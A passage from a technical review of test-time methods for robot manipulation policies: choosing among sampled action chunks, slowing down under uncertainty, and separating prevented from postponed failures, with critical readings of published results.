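BID and related methods compare a chunk with the robot's earlier plans. Another group of methods compares chunks only within the current batch and assumes that a chunk with many similar neighbours is better than an isolated one. Rosasco and colleagues focused on the outliers that a diffusion policy sometimes produces, because of an unlucky draw or because it has learned from a clumsy demonstration. One bad chunk can take the robot somewhere the training data never covered.

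Their method, KDPE, draws 100 chunks and executes eight actions of one of them. It compares the chunks only at the eighth action, the last one the robot will carry out before it replans. For two such actions, let d be the distance between the gripper positions, θ the angle between the gripper's orientations and g the difference in how far the gripper is open. Their similarity is proportional to

exp(−½ · [d²/σ_p² + θ²/σ_r² + g²/σ_g²]),

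where the three σ values set how close counts as similar. The density of a chunk is its average similarity to all 100 chunks, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest density.

Rosasco and colleagues tested two network types on ten simulated task settings. They also ran a control that picks the chunk with the lowest density.

| Choice among 100 chunks | Convolutional network | Transformer |
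|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Highest density at the eighth action | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Highest density over the whole chunk | 84.2% | 78.6% |
| Lowest density at the eighth action | 71.6% | 71.3% |

With 1,000 episodes per cell (3,000 for the random choice), the 3.3-point gain for the convolutional network is between two and three standard errors, while the 1.9-point gain for the transformer could be chance. The control, which picked the least typical chunk, had a much larger effect, leaving the two networks with success rates of 7% and 2% on Tool Hang. Outliers clearly hurt performance on a precise task, but a random draw already avoids them most of the time. Always choosing the most typical chunk therefore helps much less than always choosing the least typical one hurts.

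Choosing the sample with the highest density over the whole chunk did no better than choosing at random. Rosasco and colleagues suspect that 100 samples are too few to estimate a density over so many dimensions. KDPE also doesn't take the previous call into account. If 52 of the 100 samples follow one route at one call and only 48 follow it at the next, the robot may change routes. This happens less often when the robot executes eight actions between calls than it would at h = 1.

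On a real arm, KDPE did slightly better in all four tests: 48 against 45 successes in 50 trials at picking up a plush toy, 45 against 44 in 50 when a sponge replaced the toy, 44 against 41 in 100 at sorting cubes, and 7 against 6 in 10 at loading a coffee machine. The combined gain was eight successes in 210 trials, less than one standard error. But KDPE adds little computing time. On an Nvidia RTX 3080, sampling one chunk took 77 milliseconds, sampling the other 99 added 13 milliseconds, and the density calculation added 3.

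### Clusters, and a horizon from the same samples

A single density estimate can still mix up two separate groups of chunks if the σ values are too large. Chen and colleagues separate the groups explicitly. Their method, Adaptive Action Acceptance (A3), draws eight chunks and adds up the small movements in each to get a path through space. It measures the distance between two paths with some tolerance for timing, so that a sample which follows the same path a step or two late still counts as similar. Then it clusters the paths and gives each cluster the score

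S = p · exp(−D/T),

where p is the cluster's share of the samples, D is the average distance between its members and T is a constant. A tight minority can beat a loose majority. Five samples with D equal to T score 0.625 · 0.37 = 0.23, while three samples with D at a tenth of T score 0.375 · 0.90 = 0.34. From the winning cluster A3 takes the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, the medoid can't fall between two routes.

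A3 then decides how much of the medoid chunk to execute. It gives each action a consensus score, which is high if the cluster's members agree at that step. Next, it regenerates each action twice with a smaller, faster version of the action network, once with the higher-scoring actions held fixed and once with all earlier actions held fixed. An action passes if both results are close to it, and the robot executes the chunk up to the first action that fails.

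The tolerance in these checks is one standard deviation of that type of movement, a constant the policy stores for rescaling its outputs. On LIBERO, almost all actions seem to pass. With π0.5 and chunks of ten actions, A3 executed 9.8 actions on average, and halving the tolerance reduced this only to 9.6. Its success rate was 98.0%, against 97.6% for executing all ten actions every time. A3 is therefore close to always executing all ten actions of a carefully chosen chunk on this benchmark.

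The adaptive part mattered more on a real arm with chunks of 20 actions.

| Schedule | Flip a mug | Place a tape roll | Hang a mug | Stack cubes | Policy calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 5 | 50% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 91.5 |
| h = 10 | 70% | 100% | 35% | 66.7% | 32.7 |
| h = 15 | 95% | 100% | 35% | 86.7% | 17.7 |
| h = 20 | 90% | 95% | 35% | 73.3% | 12.4 |
| A3 | 95% | 100% | 60% | 83.3% | 17.2 |

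Chen and colleagues stress A3's gain on stacking cubes, but that gain is relative to h = 10, and h = 15 did better than A3 on that task. A3's whole advantage over h = 15 comes from hanging the mug, where A3 succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and h = 15 in 7, a difference of about one and a half standard errors.

A3 also did better than the default schedule on blurred camera images. Under the strongest blur, A3's success rate was 66.0% and the default's was 55.8%. A3 executed 8.1 actions per call on average and the default executed 6.3, so a longer fixed horizon might give some of the same gain. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a randomly chosen chunk with A3's horizon rule, so the value of choosing the medoid is unknown.

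### When the majority is wrong

All of these within-batch methods assume that the most common choice is correct. If a robot has to pick up the blue cup, 10 of its 16 samples might reach for the red cup beside it and the other 6 for the blue one. A majority rule would then pick the red cup and fail, whereas a random draw from the samples would pick the blue cup 37.5% of the time.

When the policy is usually wrong, taking a majority vote among more samples makes the result worse. If each sample has a 37.5% chance of being right, a vote among 16 samples is right about 16% of the time, counting half of the ties as right, and a vote among 100 is right less than 1% of the time. If each sample has a 62.5% chance of being right, a vote among 16 is right about 84% of the time. Voting makes the policy's most common choice even more common, so with only two options it helps only when each sample is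 right more than 50% of the time.

A3 and KDPE favour groups of samples that are close together as well as numerous, so their choice can differ from a simple vote. A3, for example, would choose the six blue-cup samples if their average distance D were smaller than that of the other ten by at least 0.51 · T. Neither closeness nor numbers has much to do with which cup is blue. BID compares candidates only with their neighbours along the existing route, so once the robot has set off toward a cup, it tends to keep going even if the cup is the wrong one.

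Agreement among samples suggests that an action is correct when good actions cluster and errors scatter. This is plausible for a precise task that the policy has learned reasonably well. For example, a robot can hang a tool on a frame in only a few ways but can miss in many. KDPE's results fit this, because it gained most on precise tasks and on demonstrations from operators of mixed skill, whose mistakes turn up as outliers in the samples. Agreement is also useful among samples that follow the same route, where the remaining differences are mostly noise.

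Agreement among samples stops tracking correctness when the errors have a common cause, such as a mug moved from its usual corner or a misread instruction that sends most samples to the same wrong object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that A3 can't detect confident errors that stay stable across samples, because all of its checks come from the policy itself. The plush-toy test hints at the same limit. KDPE gained three successes with the toy the policy knew and one with the unfamiliar sponge, and Rosasco and colleagues suggest that the policy may have produced no suitable chunk in the failed sponge trials. They also point out that an unusual chunk is sometimes the right one. A robot that has drifted into a strange position may need a movement that is rare in the data, and KDPE would discard it.

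Random choice also has the advantage that a second attempt may turn out differently, whereas a majority rule tends to repeat the same mistake if the scene hasn't changed. Even with random choice, repeated attempts help only up to a point.

### Confidence from token probabilities

Some VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, generate actions as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible token. Most of these policies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so returns the same chunk every time. If a policy samples tokens instead, their probabilities provide another way to rank the sampled chunks.

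The obvious rule is to draw several chunks and execute the most probable. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that this helps in some cases. But a VLA fine-tuned on one set of demonstrations often becomes so sure of itself that all the samples come out the same. Their alternative, MG-Select, runs the network a second time with part of its input hidden, such as the written instruction or the robot's joint positions. It then measures how far the full prediction P is from the masked prediction Q at each token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

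C = Σ Q(x) · log[Q(x) / P(x)], summed over all tokens x.

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the masked network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. C is 0.75 if the full network gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but 0.02 if it gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. MG-Select adds up C over the first five tokens, which describe the overall shape of the movement, and executes the chunk with the highest total.

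Every candidate starts from the same prediction, so all have the same C at the first token. C differs only at later tokens, where it depends on how confident the network is after the tokens already chosen. Consistent with this, when Jang and colleagues used only the first token's C in an ablation, success on RoboCasa was 44.1%, about the same as the 43.8% for a single random sample.

MG-Select needs no separate scorer, but it works best after extra fine-tuning with the network's inputs sometimes hidden. The headline result, a rise from 5.3% to 14.2% on pick-and-place tasks with 30 demonstrations each, includes this extra training. Selection alone raised the figure to 7.2%. With 300 demonstrations, selection alone changed the average over all 24 tasks from 61.2% to 61.3%.

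On the network with the extra training and 100 demonstrations, the rules for choosing among four samples had similar success rates. Choosing the most probable chunk gave 46.8% and MG-Select gave 48.1%, a difference of about one standard error with 3,600 episodes per figure. The baselines were 42.7% for greedy decoding and 43.8% for one sample. Taking more samples didn't reliably help. Success was 46.2% with two samples, 48.1% with four, 46.1% with 16 and 48.4% with 64.

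In the two-cup example, MG-Select could beat a majority vote if the robot reaches for the red cup because it is ignoring the instruction. Hiding the instruction would then barely change the network's predictions along the red-cup chunks, so they would score low. If the network has instead confidently misunderstood the instruction, the red-cup chunks would score high.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, draw only one sample and adjust how random the draw is. When the network is sure, SCALE picks almost greedily. When it isn't, SCALE samples more widely. Its uncertainty score u compares the network's prediction p with two extremes. One, q_low, puts nearly all the probability on the top token and spreads a small remainder ε over the others. The other, q_high, gives all V tokens the same probability. The score is

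u = KL(p ‖ q_low) − KL(p ‖ q_high),

and the sampling temperature is T₀ · sigmoid(u), where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Choi and colleagues argue that u captures both how spread out the prediction is and how decisive the top choice is. Written out, however, u depends only on the probability p₁ of the top token:

u = (1 − p₁) · log[(V − 1)/(V · ε)] − p₁ · log[V · (1 − ε)].

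For example, with V = 256 and ε = 0.001, this is about 6.9 − 12.4 · p₁. The temperature is 1% of its maximum when the top token's probability is 0.9, and 66% when it is 0.5. Choi and colleagues also tested a version that used p₁ directly, which scored 56.0% on LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 63.3% for SCALE. Both versions depend only on p₁, so the difference must come from how steeply the temperature responds to it, or from chance.

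SCALE also adjusts the vision part of the network, spreading its attention over more of the next image when uncertainty rises above its recent average. Success on LIBERO's long tasks rose from 52.7% to 58.0% with adaptive sampling alone, 56.0% with adaptive attention alone, and 63.3% with both. Choi and colleagues tuned the settings on these same tasks. With those settings unchanged, SCALE raised π0-FAST's success rate from 35.7% to 38.8% on altered versions of the long tasks. On a real arm, it raised OpenVLA from 26 to 40 successes in 72 trials with familiar objects, and from 11 to 19 in 48 trials with new ones.

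When the network is uncertain, MG-Select looks for the candidate the network is most certain about, whereas SCALE lets the robot try something else. In the two-cup example, greedy decoding would always take the red cup. If one token decided between the cups, SCALE with the illustrative values above and T₀ = 1 would take the blue cup about 15% of the time, less often than plain sampling would. If the network were 90% sure of the red cup, SCALE would almost never take the blue one.

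Choi and colleagues list scores of 70.8% for MG-Select and 81.5% for SCALE on LIBERO with OpenVLA. Part of that gap arises because OpenVLA alone scored 69.1% in Jang and colleagues' tests of MG-Select and 75.7% in Choi and colleagues' tests.

### Learned scorers

A scorer trained on other data can, in principle, reject a chunk even when all the samples agree on it, for example if it has learned that the red cup is the wrong one. V-GPS ranks candidate actions with a value function, a network trained on recorded robot data to estimate how well the task will go after an action. RoboMonkey instead uses a vision-language model trained on synthetic pairs of better and worse actions.

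The robot can only choose among the chunks it has drawn, however good the scorer is. The table assumes that the robot draws 16 chunks, that each is independently good with the probability in the first column, and that a single choice determines whether the attempt succeeds. The imperfect scorer accepts 90% of good chunks and 20% of bad ones, and the robot picks at random among the accepted chunks.

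| Chance that a sample is good | One random draw | Majority vote | Imperfect scorer | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 84% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 16% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect scorer can succeed only if at least one of the N samples is good, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N if each sample is independently good with probability p. More samples raise this probability, but they hardly help the imperfect scorer, because they also add bad chunks that it accepts. A scorer that always picks the highest-scoring chunk has a related problem, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad chunk that it overrates.

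The measured gains are modest. Choi and colleagues scored 52.7% with plain OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, and they quote published results of 56.5% for RoboMonkey and 60.0% for TACO, which both use an external scorer with OpenVLA. The gains of about four and seven points are rough because the figures come from different groups' tests. SCALE scored 63.3% without a scorer.

Training a scorer also takes data and computing time, and V-GPS needs a reward function too. Jang and colleagues argue that such scorers generalise poorly to new instructions and objects. If so, they become unreliable in the same situations where agreement among the policy's samples is misleading. A scorer trained on much broader data than the policy would be less affected.

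Ranking can't help when none of the samples is good. OpenVLA succeeded in 0% of episodes on LIBERO-Pro's long tasks with swapped object positions, whether it used greedy decoding, three other sampling methods or SCALE.

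## Slowing down under uncertainty

When every sampled chunk looks doubtful, the robot can still execute one of them slowly. The idea comes from research on drones and wheeled robots, where the damage from a mistake depends heavily on speed.

### Collision costs in navigation

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted a robot to learn about obstacles by bumping into them gently. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of velocity commands and returns a number f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)) converts f into a probability of collision. They train several copies of the network, each on a different random resampling of the data, and switch off random units whenever they run a copy. The copies agree about situations that are common in the data and tend to disagree about unfamiliar ones.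 A cautious estimate of the collision probability adds this disagreement to the average:

P = L(mean of f + λ₁ · standard deviation of f).

The cost of a planned path is

C = C_task + λ₂ · P · v²,

where v is the robot's speed and C_task measures how far the path departs from what the task requires. The designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Uncertainty raises P, which makes fast paths expensive.

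Suppose the target speed is 1.6 metres per second and C_task is (v − 1.6)². For a fixed P, the optimal speed is 1.6/(1 + λ₂ · P). With λ₂ = 2 and an average f of −2, P is 0.12 when the copies agree, and the optimal speed is 1.3 metres per second. If the copies' outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and λ₁ is 2, P rises to 0.5 and the optimal speed falls to 0.8. It matters that the standard deviation is calculated before the outputs are converted to probabilities. Outputs of −4, −6 and −8 differ a good deal, but all three correspond to probabilities below 2%, so the disagreement would almost vanish after the conversion.

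In simulation, a drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to the target speed but hit the obstacle at high speed during training. With the term, its collisions were slower, though a large λ₁ also slowed its learning. To check whether the drone was just flying slower everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but much worse at the task, so the benefit came from slowing down when uncertainty was high.

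The real robots showed a similar trade-off. A drone crashed less often, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. Kahn and colleagues suspect that overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates may be one reason for the delay. During training, a model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with the uncertainty term, based on two training runs per setting. By the end of training, it avoided collisions in almost 70% of its drives with or without the term.

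Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, penalized uncertainty but removed speed from the penalty, because slowing down "is not always safe", for example on a highway. Their simulated vehicle chooses among 11 headings around a moving pedestrian, and the penalty pushes it toward headings on which its networks agree. Under four kinds of disturbed observations not seen in training, it collided less often than a version without the penalty in three cases and about equally often in the fourth, when observations randomly went missing. In another test, the vehicle faced uncooperative pedestrians after its networks had trained only with cooperative ones. The networks' uncertainty didn't rise much, so the penalty did little to make the vehicle more careful.

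### What a slower arm gains and loses

An arm that moves at 10 cm per second and replans from a new image every half second travels 5 cm between plans. At half speed it travels 2.5 cm, so a badly aimed reach goes half as far before the policy can correct it. This works only if the robot still replans every half second. If the software stretches ten planned actions into twenty and executes all twenty before replanning, the arm still travels 5 cm before the policy uses a new image.

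With the interval fixed, the slow robot carries out five of the planned actions per image instead of ten. It therefore behaves much like a full-speed robot with h = 5 and has the same drawbacks, including twice as many policy calls per task and more repeated starts. Slowing down has some advantages over a shorter horizon. The policy is called no more often per second, an arm that keeps moving during the computation gets half as far from its position in the last image, and a collision carries a quarter of the energy.

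Slowing down doesn't by itself change where the arm is going. If the policy reaches for the corner where the mug used to be, the arm still arrives at the empty corner, just later. The policy gets more images along the way, but they help only if they change its prediction.

Moving slowly also uses more of the step limit. With a limit of 600 actions, a task that normally takes 350 actions would need 700 at half speed and time out. If the arm slowed to half speed only for the most uncertain 40% of the task, it would need 490.

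Slow motion can also cause failures when objects are moving. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to pick bags off a conveyor belt, scan them and put them in a basket, then doubled the belt's speed without retraining. A diffusion policy trained on demonstrations at the original speed succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, and one trained on accelerated demonstrations succeeded in 27.

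Changing the arm's speed also changes what the policy observes. During teleoperation, the arm lags slightly behind the operator's commands. With a lag of 0.1 seconds, it is 1 cm behind at 10 cm per second and 0.5 cm behind at half that speed, so the same commands put the arm in a different place. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that run faster than their demonstrations. It trains the policy to predict the positions the arm reached instead of those the operator commanded, and uses a more accurate controller to follow them.

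### How current methods set an arm's speed

SAIL is meant to make robots faster, and it slows them only for delicate actions. It uses two speeds, which it sets by changing the time between actions:

c = k · c_slow + (1 − k) · c_fast.

The factor c multiplies the demonstration's time step, so a smaller c means faster motion. The flag k is 1 during a critical action and 0 otherwise. For demonstrations with 20 actions per second, c = 0.2 shortens the step from 50 to 10 milliseconds, making the motion five times as fast.

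Two signals can set the flag. Before training, a clustering program marks the parts of the demonstrations where the path is geometrically complicated, and the policy learns to predict these marks along with its actions. At run time, the software also checks whether the gripper opens or closes in the predicted chunk. Neither signal measures how uncertain the policy is.

Removing SAIL's two-speed rule lowered success by up to 31% on precise simulated tasks. The rule keeps success high partly by slowing the robot down. On Square, SAIL succeeded 86% of the time but ran only 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrations. A diffusion policy with uniformly accelerated actions ran 2.2 times as fast and succeeded 55% of the time. On two real robots and seven tasks, SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 trials and the accelerated diffusion policy in 34. This comparison covers the whole system, including SAIL's better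 controller, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the speed rule.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPEEDTUNING*, let a second network learn the speed by reinforcement learning while the original policy stays fixed. The network looks at recent observations and picks a speed v from a short list. At each step it earns

α · v^β + (1 if the task succeeds),

where α sets how much speed is worth relative to success. The software then interpolates the chunk, so that at v = 2 a chunk of 100 actions becomes one of about 50. The resulting policies ran more than 2.4 times as fast as the originals. When removing a tea bag from a cup, the robot moved at twice the original speed while it grasped the swinging tag, and at four times while it threw the bag away. When pouring almonds, it slowed down for the pour itself and still finished in 200 steps instead of 500. The network learned these speeds from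 successes and failures, with no measure of uncertainty as input, much like the learned rules for ending a chunk.

The most useful evidence on slowing comes from Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*. A user requests a speed, and the software adjusts each chunk without retraining the policy. Plain slowing splits every step into smaller ones. FreeSpeed slows less when the steps in a chunk point in inconsistent directions. For each pair of neighbouring steps it computes one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and takes the largest value in the chunk, I. The factor that scales the steps is

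f = f_c + (f_s − f_c) · exp(−50 · I).

For slowing, f_s equals the requested speed and f_c is closer to 1, the original speed. If the sharpest turn in the chunk is 10 degrees, I is 0.015 and f lies about halfway between f_s and f_c. At 30 degrees, I is 0.13 and f is almost exactly f_c, so one sharp turn cancels most of the slowdown.

Hu and colleagues tested requested speeds on four real tasks (20 trials each) and ten LIBERO-90 tasks (50 trials each).

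| Requested speed | Real arm, plain slowing | Real arm, FreeSpeed | Simulation, plain slowing | Simulation, FreeSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | – | 89% | – |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 96.2% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 93.8% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 90.0% | – | – |

Plain slowing made the policies clearly worse. FreeSpeed kept success near the original rate, partly because it slowed the arm less than requested. At a requested speed of 0.3, the real arm moved at 0.47 of its original speed. It succeeded 93.8% of the time at that speed, more often than plain slowing did at the faster speed of 0.57 (82.5%), a difference of about two standard errors.

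The policy in these tests receives the last eight camera frames, which is probably part of why slowing hurt performance. At half speed, those frames show half as much movement as in the demonstrations, so the policy has to act on inputs it never saw in training. Slowing didn't hurt every task, though. In simulation, the success rate for putting a red mug on the left plate rose from 64% to 82% at half speed, while the rate for putting a chocolate pudding beside a plate fell from 80% to 74%, and to 38% at 0.3 times normal speed.

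SAIL, SpeedTuning and FreeSpeed all bring the arm closer to the demonstrated speed when the motion is delicate. SAIL and SpeedTuning start from speeds above the demonstrations, so they slow down for delicate actions. FreeSpeed, in tests where it was asked to run slower than the demonstrations, slows down least during these actions. The three methods' results support returning to the speed the policy learned, rather than slowing down whenever the policy is uncertain.

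None of these methods was tested on an arm that drops below its demonstrated speed because its policy is uncertain. FreeSpeed's experiments come closest, but in them a user requests the slower speed for the whole task. A robot that slowed down only when uncertain would spend less time at unfamiliar speeds, so it might lose less performance than the plainly slowed arm did. To show that the uncertainty signal helps, a test would have to compare this robot with one moving at a constant speed equal to its average, as Kahn and colleagues did with their constant penalty, and with one moving at full speed with a shorter execution horizon.

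### The dispute over low entropy

Two manipulation methods use the spread of sampled actions to set speed, but they move faster when the spread is larger. Operators have many reasonable ways to move through free space but few ways to insert a peg into a hole, so DemoSpeedup treats low action entropy as a sign of precise work.

Guo and colleagues first train an ordinary policy on the original demonstrations and sample many chunks from it at every recorded frame. They compute the entropy of the samples and use a clustering program to separate low-entropy stretches from the rest. They then drop more frames from the high-entropy stretches than from the low-entropy ones, and train a new policy on the shortened recordings. For the two-armed ACT policy, the results on two simulated tasks were:

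| Training data | Cube transfer, success | Cube transfer, steps | Peg insertion, success | Peg insertion, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 72% | 291 | 21% | 452 |
| Everything twice as fast | 80% | 167 | 27% | 242 |
| Everything three times as fast | 47% | 126 | 7% | 163 |
| DemoSpeedup | 81% | 121 | 30% | 151 |

DemoSpeedup was about as reliable as constant doubling and slightly quicker than constant tripling, which is good evidence that entropy identifies the stretches that can be sped up. DemoSpeedup also did better than a rule that used the simulator's contact data to treat the moments around each contact as precise. Some of the moments that need care involve no contact, such as drawing the gripper back from a plate without knocking it over. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher success rates partly to shorter episodes, which leave less room for compounding error, whereas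 slowing a robot makes its episodes longer.

*HiPolicy* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) applies the same reading while the robot is working. Its policy predicts motion at several time resolutions at once. The controller always executes 15 actions per second, so coarser actions, which are spaced farther apart in time, move the arm faster. The software draws 100 samples, averages the entropy over all the predicted actions and compares it with preset thresholds. Below the lowest threshold, the robot executes the finest actions, and above the higher ones it executes coarser actions.

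On five RoboTwin tasks, this rule cut the average episode from 139 steps to 100, while success fell from 45% to 41%. With 100 attempts per task, the drop in success could be due to chance. The baseline never switched, so the comparison doesn't show whether using entropy to time the coarse actions works better than a constant mix.

AAC, by contrast, executes a chunk as long as its samples agree, which seems to treat low entropy as a sign that the robot can act without a new observation. The two interpretations of entropy are compatible because HiPolicy uses its average level and AAC uses its rise along the chunk. The table applies both measures to four invented chunks of six actions, with a threshold of 3 for the average level.

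| Situation | Entropy of each action | Average | Speed by level | Actions executed by rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, then a free choice of route | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2.0 | slow | 3 |
| Long insertion | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | slow | 5 |
| Reach through free space | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.2 | fast | 5 |
| Reach with an early fork | 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.3 | fast | 2 |

Both rules make the robot more careful at the grasp and let it hurry in free space. This would also explain how AAC can choose short chunks around a grasp even if the samples there are close together. The long insertion is harder to justify. The robot moves slowly but executes five of its six actions based on one image, when a small error in the observed position matters most. Under Park and colleagues' sensitivity measure, the robot would replan early there.

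The two approaches do conflict when both use the level of uncertainty. Uncertainty Proxy, with its variance threshold, executes the most actions when the samples agree, which is when DemoSpeedup assumes the most care is needed. Uncertainty Proxy's poor results on LIBERO are consistent with DemoSpeedup's interpretation, although its averaging of samples may also be to blame. However, Feng and colleagues found that their denoising score, which should be low when only one action is possible, was higher during precise work on LIBERO.

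DemoSpeedup computes entropy on the training demonstrations, where every situation is familiar, so a wide spread of actions mostly reflects the operators' freedom to do the task in different ways. HiPolicy computes it at run time, when the sampled actions may also vary because an object is in a position not seen in training. Its rule would then speed the arm up in the kind of unfamiliar situation where Kahn and colleagues' drone slows down.

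The drone can respond to unfamiliar places because its signal comes from disagreement between separately trained networks. Kahn and colleagues argue that a single network that learns to predict its own variance captures the noise in its data and gives no reliable warning about unfamiliar inputs. The spread of one policy's samples has a similar weakness, because both casual motion and a strange scene can widen that spread. An arm that should speed up during casual motion and slow down in a strange scene would need a separate signal for each.

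## Failures prevented and failures postponed

Shorter chunks, sample selection and slower motion change how an attempt unfolds but not always whether it succeeds. Suppose a robot reaching for a bottle is about to knock over a cup, and one of these adjustments interrupts the reach. If the robot then goes around the cup and finishes the task, the adjustment has prevented a failure. If it knocks over the cup ten seconds later, or hovers beside it until it reaches the step limit, the adjustment has only postponed the failure. An adjustment can also cause a failure, for example when an extra replan sends the arm onto a different route halfway through a grasp.

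### What a success rate hides

Most tests of adaptive methods give one success rate at one step limit, so early collisions, late collisions and timeouts all count equally as failures. The invented figures below describe 100 attempts, each limited to 600 actions.

| Schedule | Successes | Collisions or drops | Timeouts | Median step of the first collision or drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 60 | 25 | 15 | 150 |
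| Adjustment A | 60 | 5 | 35 | 150 |
| Adjustment B | 60 | 25 | 15 | 320 |

All three rows have a success rate of 60%. Adjustment A turns 20 collisions into timeouts, and adjustment B only delays the collisions.

A higher success rate doesn't prove that an adjustment prevented mistakes. If an attempt needs 620 actions, slightly more than the step limit, and an adjustment saves 30, the attempt succeeds even though the robot avoided no mistake. Slowing the arm can make an attempt fail because it runs out of steps.

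Testing at several step limits separates slow attempts from stuck ones. If adjustment A goes from 60 successes to 75 when the limit is raised to 1,200 actions, 15 of its timeouts only needed more time. If it stays at 60, the robot was stuck in the attempts that timed out. The plain policy has to be tested at the same longer limit, because it may also use the extra time to try again.

Running both schedules from the same starting positions shows which failures the adjustment may have prevented, but a failure can also become a success by chance. If a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from every start is run twice over 100 starts, the second run will on average succeed in 24 places where the first failed and fail in 24 where the first succeeded. The comparison therefore needs a second run of the plain policy as a control. In Feng and colleagues' test, DVAC and the fixed horizon never failed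 from the same position. Chance alone can explain this, because independent failures would have overlapped in only 0.4 of the 400 positions on average.

It also helps to record the step at which the first serious error happens and to plot the share of attempts that have had such an error by each step. The curve moves to the right but ends at the same height if the adjustment only postpones errors, and ends lower if it prevents them. The average time to failure is less useful, because an adjustment that prevents only early failures raises the average without delaying anything. Counts by cause, such as collisions, drops, wrong objects and timeouts, show whether one kind of failure has replaced another.

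### Random and systematic failures

Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can try three times. If each attempt fails independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the robot succeeds 93.6% of the time. Now suppose the policy always fails from 30% of starting positions, perhaps because the training data never covered them. To reach 60% overall, it must succeed 85.7% of the time from the other positions. With three attempts, the robot then succeeds 69.8% of the time, and more attempts can't raise this above 70%.

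In general, if s is the success rate of a single attempt and f is the share of starting positions from which the policy always fails, success within n attempts is

S(n) = (1 − f) · [1 − (1 − p)^n], with p = s/(1 − f).

| Attempts | f = 0 | f = 15% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 82.8% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.0% |

A single attempt per start gives the same result in every column, so an ordinary benchmark score doesn't reveal f. Drawing new samples from the same policy, or replanning and letting the robot try again, can correct random failures but not systematic ones, because the new chunks come from the same network with the same gap in its training. This would explain why the gains of AAC and DUAC on LIBERO-Pro nearly vanish at the largest shift.

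The model doesn't account for failures that are systematic at one execution horizon but not at another. DEHP's large gains on table assembly came from changing only the horizon, so many of the failures at the fixed horizon didn't come from a lack of skill. The ceiling depends on what the robot can do under the adjustment, so an adjustment that varies the horizon can move it.

The other is that a failed attempt changes the scene. Suppose no starting position is hopeless, but each failed attempt has a probability d of leaving the task impossible, for example because the cup has rolled off the table. Success within n attempts is then

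S(n) = p · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)), with r = (1 − p) · (1 − d).

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.6, and each failure has probability d = 0.5 of damaging the scene so that no retry can work, three attempts reach a 74.4% success rate and further attempts can't raise it above 75%. A plateau in the success rate can therefore come from systematic failures, from damage or from both. Resetting the scene between attempts would distinguish the two causes.

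### Retrying with the same policy

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) test this model most directly in *FAR*. They trained diffusion policies on 3 to 100 demonstrations per task and let the robot make up to five attempts. After a failure, the arm returned to its starting pose, but the objects stayed where the attempt had left them. Each average below covers six settings, with 150 episodes per setting.

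| Schedule | ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | Robomimic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Up to five plain retries | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Retries that avoid earlier failed actions | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| FAR | 63.4% | 70.9% |
| Five independent attempts (calculated for each setting) | 95% | 92% |

Plain retries turned about a quarter of the failed episodes into successes, far fewer than independent attempts would have. The success rate rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off, as the ceiling model predicts. Hao and colleagues observed that the robot often repeated similar behaviour, and they attribute the plateau to the policy's initial ability. Some of the shortfall may instead have arisen because a failed attempt could move the objects and make the task harder.

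Retries raised the success rate from 46.7% to 80.7% for opening a door, but only from 36.0% to 37.3% for poking a cube. Five independent attempts at the initial success rates would have reached 96% and 89%. The robot already executed one action at a time, combined from the predicted chunk, so the execution horizon could not be shortened further.

Bellman-Guided Retrials, in the third row, resembles the sample-selection methods described earlier. It samples from the same policy but steers away from actions that failed before, and on average it did no better than plain retries. Hao and colleagues also ranked the samples with V-GPS, the learned value function, which did about as well as plain retries on six of the settings (68.8% against 68.3%).

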